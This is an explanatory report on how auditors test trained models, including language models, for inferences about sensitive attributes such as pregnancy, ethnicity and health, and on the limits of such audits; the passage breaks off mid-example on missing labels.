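# Auditing trained models for sensitive inferences: methods, detection limits, and why audits after training find only part of what was learned

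## What an audit of a model's inferences asks

Auditing a trained machine-learning model for sensitive inferences means testing whether it can work out protected facts about people from data that does not state them. A sensitive attribute is a fact that law or custom protects, such as a person's health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation (the exact list depends on the law that applies). A sensitive inference is a model's estimate of such a fact. The methods come mostly from fairness auditing, which checks whether a system treats groups of people differently, and privacy auditing, which checks whether it reveals data about individuals.

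In the best-known case, the journalist Charles Duhigg reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that the American retailer Target used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from their shopping, early enough to reach them before they started buying baby products. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, retells the story because the purchases behind the estimate were so ordinary: unscented lotion, scent-free soap, cotton balls and vitamins. One father complained about the baby advertisements his family was getting, and only later learned that his teenage daughter was pregnant. Holder (2020), writing about the same case, defines an inference as "information that can be reasonably predicted from pre-existing data". One correct guess doesn't show how often the algorithm was wrong, but the case does show how such an inference works. Lotion and vitamins served as proxies,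 meaning ordinary features that correlate with a sensitive attribute, and the company acted on the estimate it drew from them.

### Memorizing a record, inferring an attribute

Suppose a retailer trains a model on the purchase histories of thousands of customers, some of them labeled as pregnant. If the model can later reproduce one customer's history or pregnancy label, it has memorized her record. But the model could also infer that a customer is pregnant without having trained on her record, by learning from other people's data that certain purchases go with pregnancy and applying that pattern to her purchases. Deleting her data before training would stop the model from reproducing her history but would do almost nothing to stop it from inferring her pregnancy.

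*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes the difference by the model's role. The model acts as a data store when it regurgitates training records and as an inference engine when it deduces attributes from whatever input it is given. Of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 that *Position* reviewed, 92% dealt with memorized training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. The other 8% covered inference and two other problems.

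*Beyond Memorization* (2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. It used real Reddit profiles to test inferences about attributes such as location, income and sex. The best result was 85% accuracy on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do the same work.

### Two places where data come together

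An inference like Target's combines data twice, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 2% of shoppers are pregnant, and that each of the four products is three times as common in a pregnant shopper's basket as in anyone else's. The model learns that factor of three in training, from the baskets of many people, and retains it afterward.

When a customer buys lotion, the odds that she is pregnant rise from 1:49 to 3:49, or about 6%, which is too low to justify sending her a leaflet. If she buys all four products, and the purchases are independent within each group, the odds triple four times to 81:49, or about 62%. This second combination joins several facts about one person while the model is in use. (Real purchases are not independent, and their timing matters. Blanke (2022) describes the Target pattern as a sequence, with lotion first and other purchases several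 weeks later.) An auditor who tests the products one at a time will never see a probability above about 6% and will miss the inference.

In practice, the second combination adds more for some attributes than for others. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages that a filter flagged as stating a demographic fact outright, then had a language model guess the volunteers' demographics from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong labels and missed members of a group.

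| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of the history, the smallest portion the researchers tested. For age, it typically needed 70%. The idea that harmless messages gradually reveal a trait therefore fits the age result much better than the other two. Some of the early text contained obvious clues, such as Portuguese, which points to Brazil.

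An audit has to count wrong inferences as well as correct ones, because a company can act on either. In the same data, the model identified only half of the women as women, often because it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

### What there is to look at inside a model

The retailer's model could be a short formula, but most models auditors now examine are neural networks, which are much longer chains of arithmetic. The input, whether a basket of goods or a typed message, first becomes a list of numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in stages, called layers, and each layer produces a new list for the next. The last layer gives the output, which may be a probability of pregnancy or, in a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT, the likely next piece of text.

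The multipliers are the network's weights, which stay fixed after training and are the same for every customer. The intermediate lists are its internal states, or activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. If the network estimates something about a particular person on the way to its answer, an auditor would look for that estimate in the internal states.

To set a network's weights, the developer runs examples, called training data, through it, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Because a network can do well on these examples by memorizing them, the developer tests it on other examples held back from training, called test data. Nobody chooses what each number in the middle of the network represents, and training can produce patterns that the task doesn't require, which is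 called overlearning. A model can therefore estimate pregnancy without its developer knowing.

### Three questions

*Can the model produce the inference?* To test this, the auditor gives the model data about people whose attribute is on record and checks whether the model outputs the attribute. The result can depend on the form of the request. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses an indirect request, in which a made-up user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and the model fills in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style information box about that user with "Male". The paper calls all the inferences a language model makes about the person it is talking to the "user model".

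*Is the attribute encoded?* An attribute is encoded if it can be read from the model's internal states, even if it never appears in the output. Auditors usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from those states. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran scripted conversations in which a user never mentioned race but asked about foods (such as miso soup), drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with one group. In Google's Gemma 2 model, the probe predicted "Asian" for 98.8% of the conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of the neutral ones. But when the user asked "What is my race?", the answers named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, so an auditor who only asked the model would have found almost no sign of the inference.

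However, a high probe score needs a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that in one well-known set of conversations, the users' wording alone, with no language model involved, predicts their attributes almost as well as the published probes do.

*Does the model use the attribute in its decisions?* A model uses an attribute if changing that attribute inside the model changes the output. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) points out that a probe cannot establish this, because it shows only that the information can be decoded, and the model may still ignore it. The paper therefore tests use by intervening on the model. In conversations that hinted at both race and gender, suppressing the internal signal linked to gender in a Mistral model cut the share of film recommendations that fitted a gender stereotype by 17 percentage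 points. The share that fitted a racial stereotype hardly changed. An auditor without access to the model's internals can run a weaker test by changing the hint in the input, holding everything else fixed, and comparing the outputs.

### One set of résumés, different answers

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a hiring study, shows how much the answers can differ. The study used 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, while the name, the pronouns, a line about memberships and languages, and a few descriptive words changed. Five language models then estimated a salary for every version.

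In a separate check, four of the models were asked to name the candidate's group. Given the full résumé, all four could do so, identifying the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions in 98.5% to 100% of answers. This was partly because the résumés contained explicit clues, such as the National Society of Black Engineers in the Black versions. From the name and title alone, the models identified 93.5% of the Arab versions but only 45.8% of the Black ones.

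The effect on salary estimates depended on the model. Comparing every pair of the six groups, separately for men and women, gives 30 comparisons. When the models were instructed to act as an ordinary recruiter reading the entire profile, DeepSeek's estimates showed a statistically significant difference in 16 of the 30, and Llama's in none. A fairer count excludes the White and Native American versions, which the models often failed to recognize. Of the 12 remaining comparisons, 5 showed a significant difference for DeepSeek and none did for Llama.

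The dollar figures make it less certain that Llama recognizes ethnicity and disregards it. Llama's estimates averaged $1,151 higher for the Asian men's versions than for the Black men's. This difference was not statistically significant, while a $591 gap between two of DeepSeek's groups was. Llama's answers varied more from one résumé to the next, so the test could have missed an effect as large as DeepSeek's. Llama also doesn't ignore identity in general. In a follow-up with 300 of the résumés, Keita and colleagues kept the descriptive words fixed and changed only the name, title and pronouns, and Llama's estimate was $1,171 higher for the male version.

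If a sound test shows that a model makes or uses an inference, negative results from other tests don't overturn that finding, however many there are. A negative result applies only to the attributes, inputs and methods the auditor tried, and only to effects large enough to detect with the number of tests run.

### What the auditor gets to see

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor can still test whether a model produces an inference, and can swap names on résumés to see whether the outputs change. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because the results show how the actual system behaves.

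*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can try every possible input, so an audit's outcome depends on which inputs the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's behaviour on the tested inputs without fixing the underlying flaw.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, give a good example of the first problem. In a simple hiring test, four open models told not to discriminate invited Black and White candidates to interview at rates within 2 percentage points of each other. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture, one model's gap grew to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Reading the models' explanations would not have helped. In further tests on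 commercial models whose decisions differed by group, the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

White-box access adds the weights and internal states, which an auditor needs to train a probe or to suppress a signal and observe the output. Some access falls in between, as when a developer reveals the probabilities behind each output but not the states that produced them. Casper and colleagues class access to the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results separately, as "outside-the-box" access. An auditor can have a complete copy of the weights without knowing whose records were used to train the model.

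The developer decides what access an outside auditor gets, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) it is often only black-box access. With that access, the auditor can test what a model outputs about people and how its decisions change when a proxy changes, but cannot directly check what the model encodes.

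## How training on many records produces inferences that no record states

A retailer that doesn't want its model to infer pregnancy could delete the pregnancy column before training, but the data would still show who bought lotion and vitamins. If the retailer then trains the model to predict who will click on a pram advertisement, the model can learn much the same pattern from those purchases. Its click prediction will then work as an estimate of whether a customer is pregnant.

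Song and Shmatikov ran a test of this kind in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019), using the medical records of over 55,000 patients. They trained a small network on 112 features, with no age information, to predict whether a patient's score on the Charlson Index, an estimate of mortality, was above zero. A probe on the network's last internal layer then correctly identified which of nine age bands a patient belonged to 32.5% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common band.

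### Ten weak proxies

The remaining columns don't have to be strong clues. Suppose 5% of people have a certain illness, and each of ten proxies is present in 60% of people with the illness and 40% of people without it. Each proxy then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, so having one raises the odds of illness from 1:19 to 1.5:19, or from a probability of 5% to about 7%. But if the proxies are independent, having all ten multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7. The odds become 57.7:19, a probability of about 75%.

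Counting people gives the same answer. Of 10,000 people, 500 are ill, and about three of them will have all ten proxies (0.6¹⁰ is roughly 0.6%). Of the 9,500 others, about one will. So three of the four people who fit the full pattern are ill, and the 75% applies to only about four people in 10,000. Someone with seven of the ten proxies has only a 21% chance of being ill, because each missing proxy divides the odds by 1.5. An auditor who reports only the model's average accuracy could easily miss the handful of people to whom it assigns a high probability of illness.

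Independence here means that, among the ill and among the healthy taken separately, having one proxy doesn't make another more likely. Real proxies are rarely independent. If the ten are five pairs of duplicates, such as a postcode and a telephone area code, the factor is only 1.5⁵ and the probability is 29%. If all ten repeat a single fact, the probability stays at 7%. A model that multiplies all ten anyway will still output 75%, and the company using it will act on an inflated estimate.

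Correlation between proxies can also make them more informative in combination. Suppose half of ill people and half of healthy people have each of two features, but ill people always have both or neither, while healthy people always have exactly one. Either feature alone gives no information about whether a person is ill, but the two together determine it. Testing proxies one at a time therefore sets no upper limit on what a model can infer from the combination.

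### Totals can disclose individuals

Totals can reveal facts about individuals, even though organizations often publish them instead of records to protect people. Suppose an employer's health statistics show that the accounts department has three women over 60, and that three women in that group have diabetes. Any colleague who knows one of these women can then tell that she has diabetes, although the table names nobody. Blanking out the diabetes count won't help if readers can recover it by subtracting other totals.

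Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2026), in *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics*, built a method called DeSIA that looks for this kind of leak automatically. It assumes an attacker who knows everything in the target's record except one sensitive attribute, and who knows that nobody else in the data matches the rest of that record. A solver first finds a set of records that fits the published counts, then searches for another set in which the target has a different value for the sensitive attribute. If there is none, the first value is certain. Otherwise, DeSIA generates 20,000 artificial datasets that include the target, computes the same counts for each, and trains a classifier to estimate the target's value from the counts.

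Mao and colleagues tried this on US Census Bureau data, with Hispanic origin as the sensitive attribute and only one published count for every four people. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random person who has the attribute above a random person who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. DeSIA scored 0.75, and the best earlier attack scored 0.64. The people most at risk were more exposed than this average suggests, because DeSIA could correctly pick out 14% of the people with the attribute while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand of the others. Publishing more counts made the attack stronger, and adding random noise to them made it weaker.

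These figures measure only what the published counts revealed, because the researchers had replaced everyone's real value with a random one. With random values, a guesser could not use how common the attribute is or how it correlates with the rest of the record. When Mao and colleagues kept the real values, a simple guess from outside data was almost always right without any published counts. A correct guess about someone therefore doesn't prove that a table leaked information, and the same problem arises when an auditor tests a model.

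Like a table of statistics, a trained model summarizes many records, so a developer can't assume that it is safe just because it contains no individual rows. A model can also expose people who weren't in its training data, because the patterns it learned can be applied to anyone, whereas a table can expose only the people it counts.

### Overlearning

In the examples so far, the sensitive attribute had some connection with the task or the published figures. Networks also learn to recognize attributes that have almost no connection with their task, which is called overlearning. Song and Shmatikov trained networks for seven ordinary tasks and tested for each whether a probe could predict an unrelated attribute from the last internal layer. They repeated the test after "censoring", which here means training the network against a second model that is trained to predict the attribute, and penalizing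 the network when the second model succeeds.

| Task the network learned | Attribute the probe looked for | Guessing | Probe | Probe after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality score from medical records | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% |
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% |
| Gender from a face (second dataset) | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
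| Age from a tweet | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% |
| Star rating from a review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% |
| Identity from a cropped head | Whether two heads share a photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% |

Race had almost no association with gender in the face data (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the network can't have learned race as a stand-in for the gender label.

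Beating random guessing is weak evidence that a network learned to recognize race in training, since a classifier working on the raw photographs would beat it too. For a fairer comparison, Song and Shmatikov retrained each trained network on a small set of examples labeled with the sensitive attribute and compared it with a new network trained on that set alone. With a set 2% the size of the original data, the reused network was 13 percentage points better at identifying who wrote a tweet and almost 5 points better at recognizing race. They say that reused networks always did better, but in their own figures for the medical records the difference ranged from −1.2 to +0.4 points. The remaining columns in those records already contained information about age, and training for the mortality task seems to have added nothing to it.

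To find out when overlearning happens, the researchers compared networks trained on gender with networks trained on race or identity. The lower layers, which process the image first, came to resemble each other very early in training. The researchers conjecture that varied data pushes a network towards features that serve many tasks. As support, they found that a gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people ended up further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people.

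Censoring failed for several reasons. It needs a list of attributes to suppress and training examples that show them, but a model can reveal an attribute that doesn't vary in its training data. When Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, a probe could still tell four races apart with 61% to 62% accuracy, as well as when the training data included all the races. Censoring one layer also left usable information in the others. Censoring the early layers blocked reuse, but at the strongest setting it lowered accuracy on the gender task by up to 45 points. Even in a censored layer, some of the information remained and was only harder to read. A further transformation of the layer's numbers raised accuracy on race from 53.3% back to 59.4%.

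The paper's conclusion that censoring cannot suppress overlearned information is a little too strong. A different censoring method, which limits how much the network retains about its input, cut accuracy in recognizing the scene type from 31% to 2.3%, barely above guessing, and lowered accuracy on the indoor-or-outdoor task by only 1.6 points. But on the cropped heads, the same method reduced accuracy on the main task from 77% to 30%.

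*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proves that where the right label is inherently uncertain, any internal representation useful for a task must leak information about something other than the task. The theorem doesn't establish that the leaked information will be about race or health, so an auditor still has to test for each attribute.

### Piecing a fact together from scattered documents

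Language models learn from documents, so the equivalent of deleting a column is deleting every document that states the fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested what a model can still infer from the hints that remain. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples about five places identified only by code names, such as "City 50337". Each example gave a distance or compass direction between a coded place and another place. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the coded place and altered every distance by up to 200 km.

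The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. No single training example identifies a city. If City 50337 is 11,800 km from Santiago, it could be anywhere on a circle around Santiago, and only many such distances together identify it as Paris. Yet when asked which city a code stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. The models could also use the answer. Given five dishes, four of them from neighboring countries, they assigned 57% probability to the one eaten in the hidden city's country.

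To control for models that answer "Paris" to any question about an unknown city, the researchers shuffled the questions and measured how often the model gave each city's name when asked about a random code. A model that ignored the code and always named one of the five cities would be right 20% of the time. The fine-tuned models consistently beat this baseline. GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning did not, even with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, though the researchers didn't let it write out its reasoning. This suggests that the fine-tuned models inferred the cities during training rather than when they were questioned.

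Four other tasks gave more mixed results:

- **Coins.** Each example showed one toss of a coin. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses to be right nine times in ten. Asked directly, every model favored 80%. But models trained on the 80% coin favored it more strongly, and this difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. An auditor who saw only each model's preferred answer would have missed it.
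- **Functions.** From pairs of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could write down most of the simple rules, such as "add 14", but struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition.
- **Unnamed functions.** When the examples came from two different rules and gave neither a name, the models identified the pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly.
- **Odd or even.** Each example revealed only whether the sum of several hidden zeros and ones was odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct hidden values 80% probability on average.

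GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four of the tasks where the researchers compared them (they didn't train it on the named functions).

The method also failed when the hidden city was Ankara. GPT-3.5 inferred Istanbul instead, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. The model's prior outweighed the evidence, and a model that did this with a person's ethnicity would produce a confident error. Every example also stated that the codes stood for real cities, which made the task easier. Treutlein and colleagues tested no tasks about people, and they thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex reasoning that a dangerous case would need.

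### Where such reasoning breaks down

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that a model had almost no ability to infer a new fact by combining two facts it had learned in training. They taught Meta's LLaMA2-13B the birth years of invented people, along with facts such as that one person was born in the same year as another. When asked for the birth year of someone it knew only through such a link, the model was right 5.0% of the time, the same as guessing among 20 possible years. When asked whether two people were born in the same year, having learned each year separately, it was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Placing the two facts next to each other in training hardly helped. When the facts were in the prompt, accuracy on all six tasks of this type was between 84.7% and 100%.

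I don't think these results conflict.

City 50337 appeared in thousands of examples that all pointed to the same answer, whereas Hu and colleagues' model had to retrieve one stored fact to use another. The models also differed. An inference from proxies seems more like the city case than the birth-year case, because many weak clues bear on one attribute.

Results on somewhat newer models are uneven. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. One answered only in German, another gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and the third used words that began with vowels. They then showed each model samples of one chatbot's behavior in a conversation and asked it to name the chatbot. GPT-4o could name the German-speaking chatbot but mostly failed on the other two, and GPT-4o mini struggled with all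 three. Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can't do.

### Deleting the sentences that state a fact

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of deleting training data. They trained a small English language model further on Persian text and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with four plausible wrong answers. They repeated the training with different sentences removed.

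| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |
| No Persian training at all | 26.0% |

Removing every sentence that could state the fact eliminated only about a third of the gain from Persian training. Inference doesn't account for all of the rest. Some knowledge carried over from English, and Oji and colleagues suspect that the model also connected subjects and answers across neighboring sentences, so some documents may still have stated the fact across more than one sentence.

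Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from trained models, and researchers often treat a model that never saw the unwanted data as the ideal result. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that on TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark, even this model answered a considerable share of the withheld questions correctly. This is probably because the withheld examples resembled the ones it had trained on.

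Removing a whole topic works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a blocklist and a classifier to filter documents related to biological threats out of the training data, and reports that this kept models from acquiring the targeted knowledge. But biological threats are a fairly distinct subject, while clues to ethnicity or health appear in names, food, places and shopping, and a filter that caught them all would remove much of ordinary writing. *DETER* (2026) points out that even for a distinct subject, filters only estimate which documents contribute to what the final model learns.

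### What a search of the training data can miss

Even an auditor with access to the training data would have difficulty searching it for the sources of an inference. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using grammar as the test case. They trained small language models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and estimated how much each sentence had contributed to the models' learning of 15 grammatical patterns. Among the 60,000 most influential sentences for each pattern, a median of only 5.7% contained the pattern itself.

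When Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 of the other influential sentences and retrained, accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar sentences at random. Removing sentences that shared vocabulary with the test questions did less damage, so a keyword search would have picked the wrong ones. The checks used 270 trained models and about 5,700 hours of GPU time, so repeating them on a large model would be impractical. The researchers also had to specify each pattern before they could look for its sources, so their method can help explain an inference that an auditor already suspects but can't find unsuspected ones.

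Reading the data can also suggest the wrong inference. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one copy of a model to favor teams from the American South and another to favor teams from coastal states, with fewer than 100 examples each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies moved away from the original model's political answers, but in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side, which nobody could have predicted from a list of sports teams. Some of the change may be incoherence, and the experiment concerns the opinions a model states, not its guesses about users.

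A search of the training data can find plainly stated facts, which a model may have memorized, and show whether a suspected proxy is present, but it cannot list what the model has learned. Song and Shmatikov warn that it "may not be technically possible to enumerate, let alone control," what models learn. The auditor therefore has to choose particular attributes and test the finished model for each one, even when the developer can show that the training data never mentions them.

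## Choosing the attributes, the test data and the level of access

Before testing, an auditor has to choose which attributes to look for, how to establish who has them, and how much access to request, and then write down what result would count as a finding. It helps to make these decisions in order. For example, there are few official records of sexual orientation to check the model's guesses against, and an auditor can't train a probe if the developer won't share the weights.

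### Which attributes to test for

An obvious starting point is the list in Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which prohibits organizations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The categories are data "revealing" a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical convictions or union membership; data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation; genetic data; and biometric data used to identify someone. A finding about one of these attributes can have legal consequences, and because the list is set by law, the developer can't easily accuse the auditor of picking attributes to get a result. But the list leaves out age, sex and income, which matter a great deal in hiring and lending.

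Article 9 doesn't mention inferences, and in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide whether it covers them. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission to publish most of each declaration online, including details of the person's spouse or partner. A reader can infer someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself.

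In Article 9, "revealing" easily covers facts that someone deduces, but "concerning", the word used for health and sexual orientation, suggests a more direct link. The Court treated the two alike because the GDPR itself defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" a person's health status, and because a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of giving such data extra protection. Data liable to reveal a sensitive fact indirectly therefore get the same protection as data that state it.

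The ruling's scope is less certain. The reasoning is general, but the formal answer covers only the publication of data that indirectly disclose sexual orientation. A partner's name is also near-conclusive evidence of sexual orientation, whereas the imaginary shopper who bought all four of Target's products had only a 62% chance of being pregnant. The Court set no minimum probability, so nobody can say exactly when a statistical guess becomes sensitive data.

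A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, leaked in November 2025 and would have undone much of the ruling. The draft limited the extra protection to data that directly reveal a trait, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones, notices an employee visiting a clinic at lunchtime and infers a health condition. Under the draft, the company could have kept that inference on file for decisions about promotion. The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal, and the chair of the EU's data protection board was "quite relieved", according to Newman's *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025).

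The published proposal still contains a new exception for AI development. A later paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, would limit this exception to sensitive data that a developer processes only incidentally. If erasing such data would require re-engineering the model, the developer would have to protect the data from further use instead, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on October 22. Article 9 and the 2022 ruling still applied at that point.

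Solove argues that sensitive facts are so easy to infer that it is nearly impossible to decide which data are sensitive. Where people live can indicate their race or religion, and their groceries can indicate their health. One overview that Solove cites covers 327 studies of such inferences. A law that protects every piece of data that could lead to a sensitive fact protects almost everything a company holds, but if it protects only stated facts, the company can infer the rest. In TeachPrivacy's *Personal and Sensitive Data*, Solove concludes that the category of sensitive data can't be made to work and that the law should regulate harm and risk instead.

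Some evidence suggests that people also care about who uses an inference. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. On average the participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences and much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so. A fixed list of sensitive attributes can't account for this difference, though the sample is too small to show how common these views are.

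Rules based on harm are difficult to apply to inferences, which often cause harm nobody notices. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) explains that US courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, but an inference can affect someone without any clear moment of injury. A woman who never sees a job advertisement because an algorithm guessed that she was pregnant has no clear injury to show a court. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* therefore argues for governing the ability to infer as well as the data, partly through enforceable impact assessments. Under such rules, an auditor would have to report that a model can infer pregnancy even if no decision depends on that inference yet.

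An auditor can use the legal list as a minimum without settling this dispute, then add attributes based on how the company uses the model. For a lender, the auditor might add age and family plans. For a chatbot that carries advertising, the auditor might add gambling and debt. The list should also include attributes for which a wrong guess by the model would hurt people. Each attribute then needs a definition precise enough to check. "Pregnant" needs a date, and "ethnicity" needs a set of categories and a rule for people who belong to more than one.

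### Finding out who has the attribute

To score a model's guesses, the auditor needs to know the right answers. The easiest way to know them is to invent the people, as Keita and colleagues did when they made twelve versions of each résumé. This also avoids exposing anyone's private data. But invented people have only the proxies that the auditor thought to include, and the wording can reveal the attribute. A model's accuracy on them is therefore weak evidence of how often it would be right about real customers.

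Asking real people is the best method for religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, because their own answers are about as close to the truth as anyone can get. It works less well for health, because people may not know they are ill. Some people will also refuse to answer, and those who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

Linked records, such as hospital or population registers matched to the company's customers, cover people who would never fill in a questionnaire. However, a hospital register lists only people who received a diagnosis, so if a model correctly detects undiagnosed diabetes, the audit will count that as an error. Mistakes in matching the records add further errors.

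When none of this is possible, auditors estimate the labels. For ethnicity in the United States, the best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts with the ethnic make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts it for the neighborhood. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to a group, which gives odds of 40:60. If members of the group are three times as likely as other people to live in this neighborhood, the odds rise to 120:60, a probability of 67%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. Labeling everyone with this surname in this neighborhood as a member of the group would mislabel about one in three of them.

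Ethnicity labels estimated from surnames and addresses can make an audit misleading, because the model may rely on the same information. If it used the same formula, it would match every label, including the wrong ones, and the audit would show perfect accuracy. A model with better evidence of people's real ethnicity would score worse, because it would disagree with the wrong labels. Estimating labels probably doesn't avoid privacy law either, because under the Court's reasoning in C-184/20, an ethnicity inferred from a surname and an address could itself be sensitive data.

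### How wrong labels distort a result

Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants from an ethnic group and 60% of everyone else, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. The auditor's labels are correct for 80% of the applicants labeled as in the group and 90% of those labeled as outside it.

- **Labeled as in the group:** 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52% approved.
- **Labeled as outside it:** 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59% approved.

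The auditor measures a gap of 7 points instead of 10 because each set contains some people from the other. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.7, so an auditor who knows both percentages can divide by 0.7 to recover the true gap.

This holds only if the lender approves correctly and wrongly labeled people at the same rate, both among group members and among everyone else. Labels based on addresses can easily break this condition. Suppose the lender marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and the auditor uses the same postcodes to assign labels. The lender approves 45% of the 1,000 people labeled as in the group and 60% of the 4,000 labeled as outside it, whatever their real ethnicity. With the same error rates as before, the group consists of 800 people from the first set and 400 from the second, so its true approval rate is 50%. The rate for everyone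 else is about 59%. The auditor measures a gap of 15 percentage points instead of about 9, and dividing by 0.7 increases the estimate to about 21.

Label quality also varies between populations. Suppose a method correctly labels 90% of a group's members and wrongly includes 5% of other people. If the group makes up 20% of applicants, 82% of the people labeled as members are members, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.9 points. If the group makes up 2% of applicants, only 27% of the people labeled as members are members, and the same gap appears as 2.7 points. Published accuracy figures are therefore not enough. The auditor should check the labels against true answers for a sample of the people in the audit, and test whether outcomes differ between correctly and wrongly labeled people.

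Wrong labels also limit how accurate a model can appear. If 80% of the labels that place people in an ethnic group are right, a model that inferred everyone's ethnicity correctly would disagree with the other 20%. An auditor could easily mistake these disagreements for a weakness in the model.

### When some labels are missing

People who decline to state an attribute are rarely a random sample, because those whom disclosure could harm most have the most reason not to answer. The auditor can calculate the highest and lowest results that their answers could have produced, instead of dropping them from the test data.

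Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Of the 400 who say they belong to a group, 200 get one (50%). Of the 500 who say they don't, 300 do (60%). The other 100 don't answer, and half of them get a loan. Ignoring these 100 gives a gap of 10 points. The two extremes are as follows:

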